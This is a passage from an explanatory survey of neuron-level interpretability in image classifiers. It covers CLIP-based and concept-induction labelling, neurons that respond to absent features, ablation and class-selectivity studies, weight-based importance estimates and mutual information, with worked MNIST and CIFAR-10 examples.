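where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The first term multiplies together the probabilities, according to CLIP, that the word describes each of those images. The second is the average of the same product over all neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The version that performed best uses the top 100 images and gives the strongest ones slightly more weight.

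Suppose a CIFAR-10 neuron's three strongest images show two birds and an airplane. CLIP assigns the word "animal" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.1, and "wing" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08. "Animal" also suits many other neurons in the layer, so its average product is 0.05, compared with 0.002 for "wing". With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are $\ln(0.1/0.05) \approx 0.7$ for "animal" and $\ln(0.08/0.002) \approx 3.7$ for "wing", so the neuron's label is "wing".

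The correct descriptions of hidden neurons are unknown. Oikarinen and Weng evaluated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found that 65.5% matched well. Their method takes only about four minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, but it ignores where in the image a channel responds, and it works only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well.

### Neurons that one word does not fit

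Describing a polysemantic neuron takes more than one word. In 2020 Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to logical formulas, such as "cat OR dog" or "water AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so a program keeps the best few short ones, adds another concept to each, and again keeps the best. Other methods group the images that activate a neuron, then label each group.

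Formulas still divide activations into "on" and "off". Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict the activation itself as a weighted sum:

$$\text{activation}(x) \approx \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$, taken from labels or from SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. The fitting procedure adds up to ten concepts, one at a time, as long as each improves the prediction enough. The hypothetical neuron from earlier, which outputs about 6 on 4s and 9s and about 2 on other digits, would be described as a constant 2, plus 4 if the image is a 4, plus 4 if it is a 9. The constant matters here because the network relies on the neuron's output of 2 on 7s.

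The images that activate a neuron most strongly often seem to account for little of its effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much each image contributed to the change in accuracy and loss. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most strongly, out of 50,000, accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. Their own labeling method, CLIP-Dissect, uses only the top 100. One channel responded most strongly to skis and snowmobiles and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a label taken from its top images misses the animals.

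Linear explanations predicted activations on new images better than single words did. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.38, which is still modest, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. A stricter test replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures how well this preserves the network's loss. A perfect explanation would score 1, and always using the neuron's average activation would score 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02.

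### Labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks

Most published labels describe networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. In their work on linear explanations, Oikarinen and Weng labelled a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100, a close relative of CIFAR-10 with images of the same size but 100 classes. Correlations were higher than for ResNet-50: 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.43 for linear explanations built from the names of classes and groups of classes, and 0.50 with a longer list of words. Small images evidently don't rule out labelling, but these neurons were in the second-to-last layer, close to the class scores, where class names should work best.

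In most MNIST examples, people name filters by eye. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Nonlinear Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that had to tell whether a grid of nine shrunken digits contained a 1 or a 6. Most filters that counted towards 1 looked like a 1, and most that counted towards 6 looked like a 6. This is less surprising given that each filter was as large as a whole digit. *ExplorerTree* (2021) used filters only 3 pixels wide and arranged 96,000 of their output images on a map by similarity. The map showed that some filters responded to the borders of digits, and "border" is a more useful name than any digit for a filter that small.

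Applying the automatic methods to these datasets raises three difficulties.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 give each image one class name and mark no regions within it. Network Dissection could treat a whole image as the region for its class, but then each class covers 10% of all pixels. A channel whose strongest 0.5% of outputs all fell on ships would score at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, barely above the cut-off. A channel whose strongest outputs were split evenly between 4s and 9s would score at most 0.025 for each and get no label. Researchers would have to change the thresholds, or run shrunken Broden images through the CIFAR-10 network, which was not trained on such scenes. Computing the annotations may be more promising. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) described patches of plant photographs with standard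 measurements of texture and edges, which need no human labels. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a feature, 27.4% held up on new images, including 40.2% of those in the middle layers and 12.0% of those in the deep ones. For MNIST, a program could similarly mark stroke directions, stroke ends and closed loops.

**Small images.** In the late layers of a CIFAR-10 network, a channel's grid may be only 4 by 4, so each output covers an 8-by-8 block of the image. If a frog's eye is 2 pixels wide, a channel that detects it perfectly may still mark all 64 pixels of the block, for a score of 4/64, or about 0.06. Naming neurons with CLIP may also work less well on small images. When Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100 images instead of ImageNet ones as the probe set, the share of output neurons with the correct name fell from 95.0% to 46.2%. CIFAR-100 also lacks many of the ImageNet classes, so image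 size is not the only possible cause. CLIP would probably do worse on MNIST, because the web captions it was trained on seldom describe the strokes of a digit.

If ships and water always appear together in the probe set, and so do deer and antlers, no method can use it to tell a ship neuron from a water neuron or a deer neuron from an antler neuron. Adding pictures of empty sea would help separate ships from water. The check on output neurons is also weak because there are only ten of them, and matching names to neurons at random would get one right on average. But every image belongs to exactly one of the ten classes, so any logical formula over class names picks out one of 1,024 subsets, and a computer can score them all.

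### Testing a label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compared 18 ways of scoring labels. Oikarinen and colleagues started with a label known to be correct and corrupted it in two ways. The missing-labels test removed half of the label's marks at random, as if "pet" covered only some pets. The extra-labels test doubled the number of marks by adding them to random other images. A sound score should fall in both tests, and they required it to fall for more than 90% of neurons. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Checking only the top images never detected the extra marks.

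Most of the failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron matches its label perfectly, and the label is scored by accuracy, the share of images on which label and neuron agree. Doubling the number of images marked with an ImageNet class, which covers 0.1% of images, lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.999. For an MNIST digit, which covers about 10%, accuracy falls to 0.9. IoU drops to 0.5 in both cases. A poor metric is therefore less of a problem for labelling MNIST neurons with digits than for labelling ImageNet neurons, but this advantage disappears for rarer features such as the crossbar that some people put on a 7.

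Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that tests that generate new pictures from a label favour labels that are too narrow. The ResNet-18 neuron's response to 98% of generated pictures of a "curly dense coat" is good evidence that curly coats activate it, but does not show what else does.

How far can chance in the choice of probe images mislead a labelling method? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the problem as machine learning in reverse: training looks for a network that fits a human concept, and labelling looks for a concept that fits a neuron. This lets them borrow a standard guarantee. If the probe images are a random sample, then with probability $1-\delta$ the chosen label's true score is within $2r$ of the best in the list, where

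$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and $|C|$ is the number of candidate labels. For accuracy, $n$ is the number of probe images. For IoU it is only the number of images that either activate the neuron or carry the label. With the 10,000 MNIST test images, ten digit names and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin $2r$ is about 0.035 for accuracy. For IoU, if about 1,000 images count, it is 0.11. A neuron that responds to one ImageNet class has only about 50 relevant images in the usual validation set, and with 1,000 candidate names the margin is 0.65, which guarantees almost nothing. Large classes help here too. The guarantee covers only the labels on the list, though, and the best of ten digit names may still be a bad description of a stroke detector.

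Yan and colleagues also measured how often labels change by drawing 100 new probe sets from the original images, allowing repeats, and relabelling each neuron with each set. For ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label came up 79% of the time on average with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 28% and 54%. Labels can also change with the size of the probe set. CLIP-Dissect called one neuron "merchandising" with 100 images, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" with 10,000 or 50,000. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that confuses ships with water will do so every time if all the images share the same bias.

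Concept induction labels a neuron by comparing images that activate it strongly with images that activate it weakly. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each of 64 neurons in a fully connected layer, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A logic program then used the objects annotated in each image and a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia to search for a description that fitted the first group but not the second.

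To test the labels, they downloaded up to 100 new images per label from Google and split them into a larger and a smaller set. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images in the larger set activated the neuron, which was the case for 32 of the 64 neurons. They then used the smaller set to check whether each of these neurons responded more strongly to images for its own label than to images for other labels. Three of the 32 failed.

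| Neuron | Label | Average activation, own pictures | Average activation, other pictures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | cars | 1.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 40 | plant | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 50 | field | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.36 |
| 61 | cars | 1.32 | 0.55 | below 0.00001 |

Neuron 28 shows why the second check is necessary. In the larger share, 97.5% of the car pictures activated it, but so did 73% of the other pictures. Neuron 61, which has the same label, clearly passed. Passing doesn't mean that a neuron responds only to what its label names. The "fence" neuron passed both checks, although 78% of the pictures of other things activated it.

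Six of the 32 confirmed neurons had the same label, "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the ten classes. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applied CLIP-Dissect to another scene classifier and got only 22 different labels for 64 neurons. Neurons that share a label may have the same function, or the labels may be too coarse to distinguish them. The same question would arise if a dozen neurons in a CIFAR-10 layer were all labeled "ship".

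### Neurons that respond to what is missing

A handwritten 9 often looks like a 4 with the top closed, so a neuron that responds to 4s but not to 9s may depend on the absence of a stroke at the top. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect would probably miss this, because they label a neuron by what appears in the images that activate it most, and the stroke is missing from those images.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and something that keeps the activation up when the concept is missing, such as another feature or a positive bias. They trained a tiny convolutional network to tell whether a 32-by-32 image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned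 a positive weight on red and blue and a negative weight on green. Its most strongly activating patches showed only red and blue pixels, so anyone labelling it from those patches would have missed the role of green.

They then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG19, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen from those that activated the channel least. By their statistical test, such patches suppressed all 512 channels of VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50.

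A NOT in a logical formula from Mu and Andreas's method means only that the neuron's active regions and the negated concept rarely overlap in the probe images, which can happen without the concept suppressing the neuron. Where the method had found a NOT in VGG19, pasting in the negated concept lowered activations no more than a random patch did (2.51 against 2.53).

The claim that nearly every channel encodes an absence is weaker than it sounds, because almost any neuron with some negative weights will respond less to some patch, and Hesse and colleagues searched for the patches that lowered the response most. Whether these patches amount to a concept that a person could name is harder to settle. In their examples, features of similar breeds suppressed a channel that responded to one breed of dog. But they had picked three clear patches by hand from eight, and for two of the channels the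 full set showed several unrelated things.

The measured effect of suppression on the network's answers also depends on the method. Pasting in the patches that most suppressed an image's most important channel changed the answer for 84% of correctly classified images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed also adds evidence for that breed. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%, so suppression matters on its own, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

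A neuron can respond to the absence of a feature, and finding that feature requires looking at the neuron's weakest responses as well as its strongest. Hesse and colleagues run activation maximisation in reverse, searching for the input that minimises the neuron's output. They use the output before the ReLU, which would turn every negative value into zero. Linear explanations use outputs after the ReLU, so they cannot distinguish a suppressed neuron from an idle one. In the first layer of a fully connected MNIST network, this search is unnecessary because the weight image already shows in black the pixels where ink lowers the neuron's output. For a neuron that responds to 4s but not 9s, the gap at the top of the 4 should be black.

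## Deleting neurons to see what breaks

A picture or a label can only describe what activates a neuron. To find out whether a network needs the neuron, researchers switch it off and measure how much worse the network performs. Neuroscientists have long studied brains through the effects of damage, but they can rarely remove one chosen cell. In an artificial network, researchers can easily remove one neuron, put it back, and remove the next.

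### Ways to switch a neuron off

Testing the neurons of an MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier by ablation takes four steps.

1. Run the test images through the trained network and record its accuracy on each class.
2. Run the same images again, replacing the output of one neuron with a fixed value. In a convolutional layer, replace the channel's whole grid.
3. Subtract the second set of accuracies from the first.
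4. Restore the neuron and move on to the next.

The weights stay the same throughout, so the other neurons cannot learn to make up for the loss.

The fixed value is usually zero. The main alternative is the neuron's average output over the training images, $\bar t_j$. The next layer then receives the neuron's usual contribution, but that contribution no longer varies with the image. As Amjad and colleagues note, this amounts to removing neuron $j$ and adjusting the bias of every neuron $k$ in the next layer:

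$$b_k \leftarrow b_k + w_{j,k}\,\bar t_j$$

The value at which a neuron is fixed can reverse a conclusion. Fixing the invented neuron from earlier at zero makes the network misread a typical 7 as a 2. Fixing it at its average output of 2.8 lowers the score for 2 from 8 in the intact network to 6.8, and the network still gets the 7 right because the score for 7 is 10. A constant push against the answer "2" is therefore enough to classify the 7 correctly, and a bias could supply it. Whether the neuron is "for" 7s then depends on whether a constant contribution counts as a function.

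Experiments disagree about whether fixing neurons at zero or at their averages does more harm. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing the channels of a CIFAR-10 network at their averages hurt it more than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. Amjad and colleagues found that this did not hold in general in their fully connected networks. Zero did less harm when they trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. When they trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the average sometimes did less harm.

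Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all neurons at once, scaled to how much each neuron's output normally varies. This tests how well a network withstands disturbances that do not line up with any one neuron.

Cumulative ablation removes one neuron, then a second without restoring the first, and so on until none are left. Researchers plot accuracy against the number of neurons removed. They can remove neurons in random order and average over several orders, or follow a ranking to test whether it captures importance. If it does, removing the lowest-ranked neurons should lower accuracy less than removing random ones, and removing the highest-ranked should lower it more.

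### Class selectivity

One popular ranking uses class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron favours one class. Morcos and colleagues borrowed the formula from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

Here $m_1$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $m_2$ is its average activation over all the other classes. A channel's activation on one image is the average over its grid. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the index ranges from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

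Suppose a neuron in an MNIST network averages 0.8 on 4s, 0.7 on 9s and 0.1 on each of the other eight digits. Then $m_1 = 0.8$ and $m_2 = (0.7 + 8\times 0.1)/9 \approx 0.17$, and the index is $0.63/0.97 \approx 0.66$. This value suggests that the neuron is strongly selective for 4s, even though it barely separates them from 9s.

| Average activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| 0.8 on 4s, 0.1 on every other digit | 0.78 |
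| 0.8 on 4s, 0.7 on 9s, 0.1 on the rest | 0.66 |
| 0 on 4s, 0.8 on every other digit | 0.06 |
| 0.8 on ten particular 4s, 0 on every other image | 1 |

The neuron in the third row identifies 4s perfectly by going quiet for them, but its index is close to zero. The neuron in the last row gets the highest possible score although it responds to very few 4s. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a similar case and compares the index with precision, the share of a neuron's top images that belong to the most common class among them. Measured on the top 1,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, the precision of a neuron that responded only to ten cat images would be 0.11, just above the minimum of 0.1.

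### Are selective neurons more important?

Morcos and colleagues studied a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They first tested how much different networks depend on single neurons. For some networks they shuffled the labels of part or all of the training set, so that a picture of a 4 might carry the label 7. A network can fit such labels only by memorising the images. They then removed neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network that has memorised random labels cannot classify new images. They removed neurons from both hidden layers of the MNIST network and channels from the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

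Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner as neurons were deleted than networks trained on true ones, and they were also more sensitive to noise. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something the network relies on. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with unshuffled labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five networks that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

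Dropout did not remove the difference. MNIST networks trained with dropout withstood the loss of about as many neurons as dropout had switched off during training. When more were deleted, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. A memorising network could withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of each piece of information.

So a good digit classifier depends little on any one neuron, which limits what we can learn from single deletions. To test whether the few deletions that hurt tend to hit selective neurons, Morcos and colleagues removed each neuron in turn and compared the rise in test-set loss (the error score that training minimises) with the neuron's selectivity. Spearman's correlation (1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite) was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so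 removing the more selective channels on CIFAR-10 tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. Ranking neurons by how much information they carry about the class gave similar results.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a plain-language account by Morcos and Barrett (2018), describes "cat neurons" as easy to interpret and concludes that they are no more important than neurons whose responses look confusing. However, the experiments measured only selectivity for classes. A neuron that responds to every vertical stroke in MNIST is easy to interpret, but its class selectivity is low because many digits contain such a stroke. The original paper acknowledges that it did not measure selectivity for features and that the result may not apply to it.

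### Deleting neurons in order of information

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) expanded their earlier study of neuron importance in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, using cumulative ablation. All their networks were fully connected. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing instead of digits.

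They first reduced each ReLU neuron's output to a single bit, $T$, indicating whether the neuron is active (above zero) on an image. They then let $Y$ be the image's class and computed three scores.

- Entropy, $H(T) = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$, is highest when the neuron is active on half of the images.
- Mutual information, $I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T\mid Y)$, measures how much knowing whether the neuron is active helps in guessing the class.
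- Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity is the largest value, over all classes $y$, of $\sum_t P(t\mid y)\log_2\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)}$. It is high if the neuron behaves very differently on one class than it does overall.

The scores can disagree, as these hypothetical MNIST neurons show. All values are in bits and assume equally common digits.

| When the neuron is active | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
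|---|---|---|---|
| only on 4s, and on all of them | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| on all images of five digits, never on the others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on a random half of the images of every digit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The invented neuron in the last row outputs at least 1 on every digit, so all three of its scores are zero, although the network needs it for 7s. Amjad and colleagues acknowledge that their one-bit version of the scores can miss neurons like this, but finer versions gave much the same results in their experiments.

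They then ranked all 200 hidden neurons of the MNIST network together by entropy and removed the lowest first. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 101 neurons with the least entropy did about as much harm as removing 101 random ones. In networks trained with dropout, removing the lowest-entropy neurons left accuracy 51 points lower than removing random ones did. This looks like strong evidence that neurons with low entropy matter most.

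This result comes from a difference between the layers. Second-layer neurons tend to score higher, so removing the 100 lowest-scoring neurons wipes out almost the entire first layer, which all information about the image has to pass through. Amjad and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment one layer at a time, and the result reversed. They removed 80 of the 100 neurons from the first hidden layer of the MNIST network with dropout.

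| Neurons removed from the first layer | Accuracy compared with removing 80 random neurons |
|---|---|
| the 80 with the least mutual information | 21.9 points higher |
| the 80 with the most mutual information | 47.4 points lower |

On FashionMNIST, removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest KL selectivity left accuracy 15 points higher than random removal did, and removing the 80 with the highest left it 31 points lower. In the second layer of the MNIST network, the ranking made almost no difference, and removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons had a negligible effect. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the second-layer neurons are active and carry a lot of information about the digit.

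In the CIFAR-10 networks, the ablation curves suggested that about 70 of the third layer's 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others changed almost nothing. In the fourth layer, which has 500 neurons, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked ones to destroy classification, yet 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. In the first layer, removing neurons in order of mutual information or KL selectivity did more harm than removing them at random, whether the highest- or lowest-ranked went first. Amjad and colleagues suspect that these neurons are informative only in combination.

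Amjad and colleagues describe their disagreement with Morcos and colleagues as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. This accounts well for the pooled MNIST results, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer of their CIFAR-10 network separately and found no advantage for selective channels. One possible reason is that their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations. Amjad and colleagues found that in their own networks the link between the scores and importance largely disappeared when they combined batch normalisation with dropout. The link was also weak in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The positive result therefore holds for fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training,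 though with exceptions. In a small FashionMNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, trained with dropout, removing the least selective first-layer neurons did more harm than removing random ones.

### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Deleting selective neurons from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn them in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos built selectivity into the training objective:

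$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability the network gives class $c$. The second contains $\mu_{SI}$, the class selectivity of the network's channels, averaged within each layer and then across layers so that wide layers do not count for more. Training minimises the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ encourages selective channels and a negative $\alpha$ discourages them. The average leaves out the output layer, since its neurons have to be selective.

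They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet20 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs 64 pixels wide in 200 classes. They trained 20 copies of each network for every value of $\alpha$.

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | no significant change |
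| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy fell at even the smallest positive value of $\alpha$ tested, and ResNet18 dropped to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. ResNet20 lost 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 by $\alpha = 0.7$. Many of its channels also became stuck at zero for every image, but switching to a variant of ReLU that prevents this did not restore the accuracy.

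The penalty applies only to individual channels, so the network could in principle keep the same selectivity in combinations of channels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. However, the combinations were always more selective than the individual channels, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty hardly affected them. Classes evidently remain easy to read from the layers near the output, even when no single channel represents one.

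Their result is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 classifiers can do without class-selective channels, particularly in the early layers. Accuracy fell when they applied the penalty only to the last three layers of ResNet20. Even if a network can learn to classify without selective neurons, those neurons may still matter in a network that has them, and deletion is still the more direct test of whether they do. Meta AI (2020) therefore goes too far when it argues, in its summary of the work, that if networks can recognise cats without cat neurons, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

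### Damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues measured importance by the loss over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argue that this hides most of what a neuron does. They removed one channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

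In the last convolutional layer, removing any single channel changed overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The researchers also removed several channels in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. On average, five deletions lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a general-purpose audio model, where switching off neurons specific to a class affected classification of that class more than switching off random neurons.

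Selectivity looks much more useful by this standard. Removing a more selective channel hurt the worst-affected class more, even though it reduced overall accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's selectivity for each class, which class would suffer most from its removal. On channels from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, which is far above chance for 365 classes.

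With so many classes, the largest accuracy drop for any one class will always be partly luck. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class for the places data and only 50 for ImageNet, where one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Their comparison with random directions helps rule out luck as the explanation for the large drops. They mixed a layer's channels at random, as Bau and colleagues had done, and removed one of the resulting directions at a time. Luck would have produced equally large drops for these directions, but the drops were smaller, so the large ones are a property of the individual channels.

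Overall accuracy is less likely to hide damage to a single class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because with ten classes a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is hard to overlook. It can still hide damage when gains on one class cancel losses on another. Meyes and colleagues tested each digit separately and found that some neurons in their MNIST network mattered for most digits, some for a few, and some for none.

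### Are large weights the important ones?

Deleting every neuron in a large network takes a lot of computing, so it would be convenient to estimate a neuron's importance from its weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights predicted the damage from removing it well, both overall and to the worst-affected class. Meyes and colleagues likewise found that the distribution of a neuron's incoming weights indicated its importance.

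Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, using the small network LeNet-5 and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The title is misleading here because they use "neuron" to mean a single weight. Setting a weight to zero cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the neuron intact.

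They ranked all the weights in a network by absolute value and again by how much accuracy changed when they set each weight to zero. Slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. They call this overlap low, although two unrelated rankings would overlap by only about 10%.

Next, they changed a tenth of the weights at a time. In ResNet-18, adding a small constant to the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 15 for the next tenth, 1 for the smallest and 6 for a random tenth. Scaling the largest tenth up or down lowered accuracy by 74 and 79 points, but scaling changes large weights by larger amounts, so it doesn't compare the tenths fairly.

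Finally, they set weights to zero, held them there, and retrained the rest of the network for 20 rounds. The networks recovered from losing any tenth of the weights except the largest. Within that tenth, removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% did the lasting damage to the ResNets. The paper reports the size of this damage inconsistently, as 10 to 20% in the abstract but as both ResNets stuck near chance on CIFAR-10 in the results section.

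Chen and colleagues concede that they did not measure the variation between runs and that deleting a single weight from a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes their ranking by importance most reliable for LeNet-5. They also ranked the weights of all layers together. If large weights cluster in particular layers, removing the top tenth may cripple one layer, just as Amjad and colleagues' pooled ranking wiped out the first layer of their MNIST network. Chen and colleagues' result gives little reason to doubt that a neuron's total weight is a useful rough guide to its importance, although they present it as a challenge to the idea that weight size equals importance.

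### When nothing breaks

Most single deletions change accuracy very little, but a neuron can contribute to the network's answers even if deleting it alone changes none of them. Suppose neurons A and B in an MNIST network both respond to the stroke that closes the top of a 9. On a typical 9, the score for 9 is 5 points above the score for 4, and each neuron contributes 4 points to that lead. Deleting either neuron alone leaves a lead of 1 point, so the network still answers "9". Deleting both puts 4 ahead by 3 points, so the network answers "4". Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore miss that together they separate 9s from 4s.

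A result of no change has several possible causes, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Why accuracy did not change | How to check |
|---|---|
| The neuron has no effect on the output | The class scores do not move on any image |
| The network has evidence to spare | The scores or the loss change although the answers do not |
| Another neuron supplies the same evidence | Removing both does more harm than the two separate removals added together |
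| Gains on one class offset losses on another | Measure accuracy for each class |
| The test images lack what the neuron responds to | Test on images chosen for it, such as 7s with a crossbar |

Meyes and colleagues removed neurons from their MNIST network in pairs and, according to Amjad and colleagues, often found more damage than the two single removals had caused in total. A recent language-model study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), examined a group of six neurons involved in choosing "an" before a vowel. The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model, on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing any one of the six as well left the difference between 0.06 and 0.07. In another group, which copies text from earlier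 in the prompt, removing one particular neuron raised it from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy varies from group to group, so researchers have to measure it each time.

Testing every combination of neurons is not feasible. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, which can all be tested in a small MNIST network, but about $10^{30}$ subsets. Removing neurons in order of a score takes only about 100 steps per layer, which is why Amjad and colleagues recommend it for forming hypotheses about redundancy. Other approaches measure the information that a set of neurons carries jointly, as relay information does, or group neurons whose removal has similar effects.

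Mutual information scores for single neurons can miss neurons that are informative only in combination, while single deletions have the opposite weakness. For example, in a task with two classes, two neurons might each be active on half of the images in each class. The class is 1 if exactly one of them is active and 0 otherwise. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it completely. Deleting either one would reduce the network to guessing, so deletion would detect both, whereas a ranking by mutual information would put both at the bottom.

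Leavitt and Morcos point out that even a large drop in performance after deleting a neuron does not show that a network needs such a neuron to do the task, because the network was trained with the neuron present. Retraining after the deletion would test whether it does, by giving the remaining neurons a chance to take over.

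## Measuring which neurons carry which digit

Deleting neurons one at a time can miss those whose information is duplicated in other neurons, and scoring them one at a time can miss those that are informative only together. Finding the neurons that carry information about a digit through a network therefore requires a measure that applies to groups, usually mutual information.

### One neuron and two

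The mutual information between a neuron's output $T$ and the class $Y$ is also the average fall in entropy, or uncertainty about the class, when we learn the output:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid T)$$

$T$ can stand for the outputs of several neurons read together. The information in a group usually differs from the sum of the information in its members. Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and neurons A and B are each either on or off.

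| How the pair encodes the class | A alone | B alone | Both together | Lost without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: class 1 if exactly one of them is on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies: both on for class 1, both off for class 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both pairs hold exactly 1 bit, but adding up the single scores gives 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

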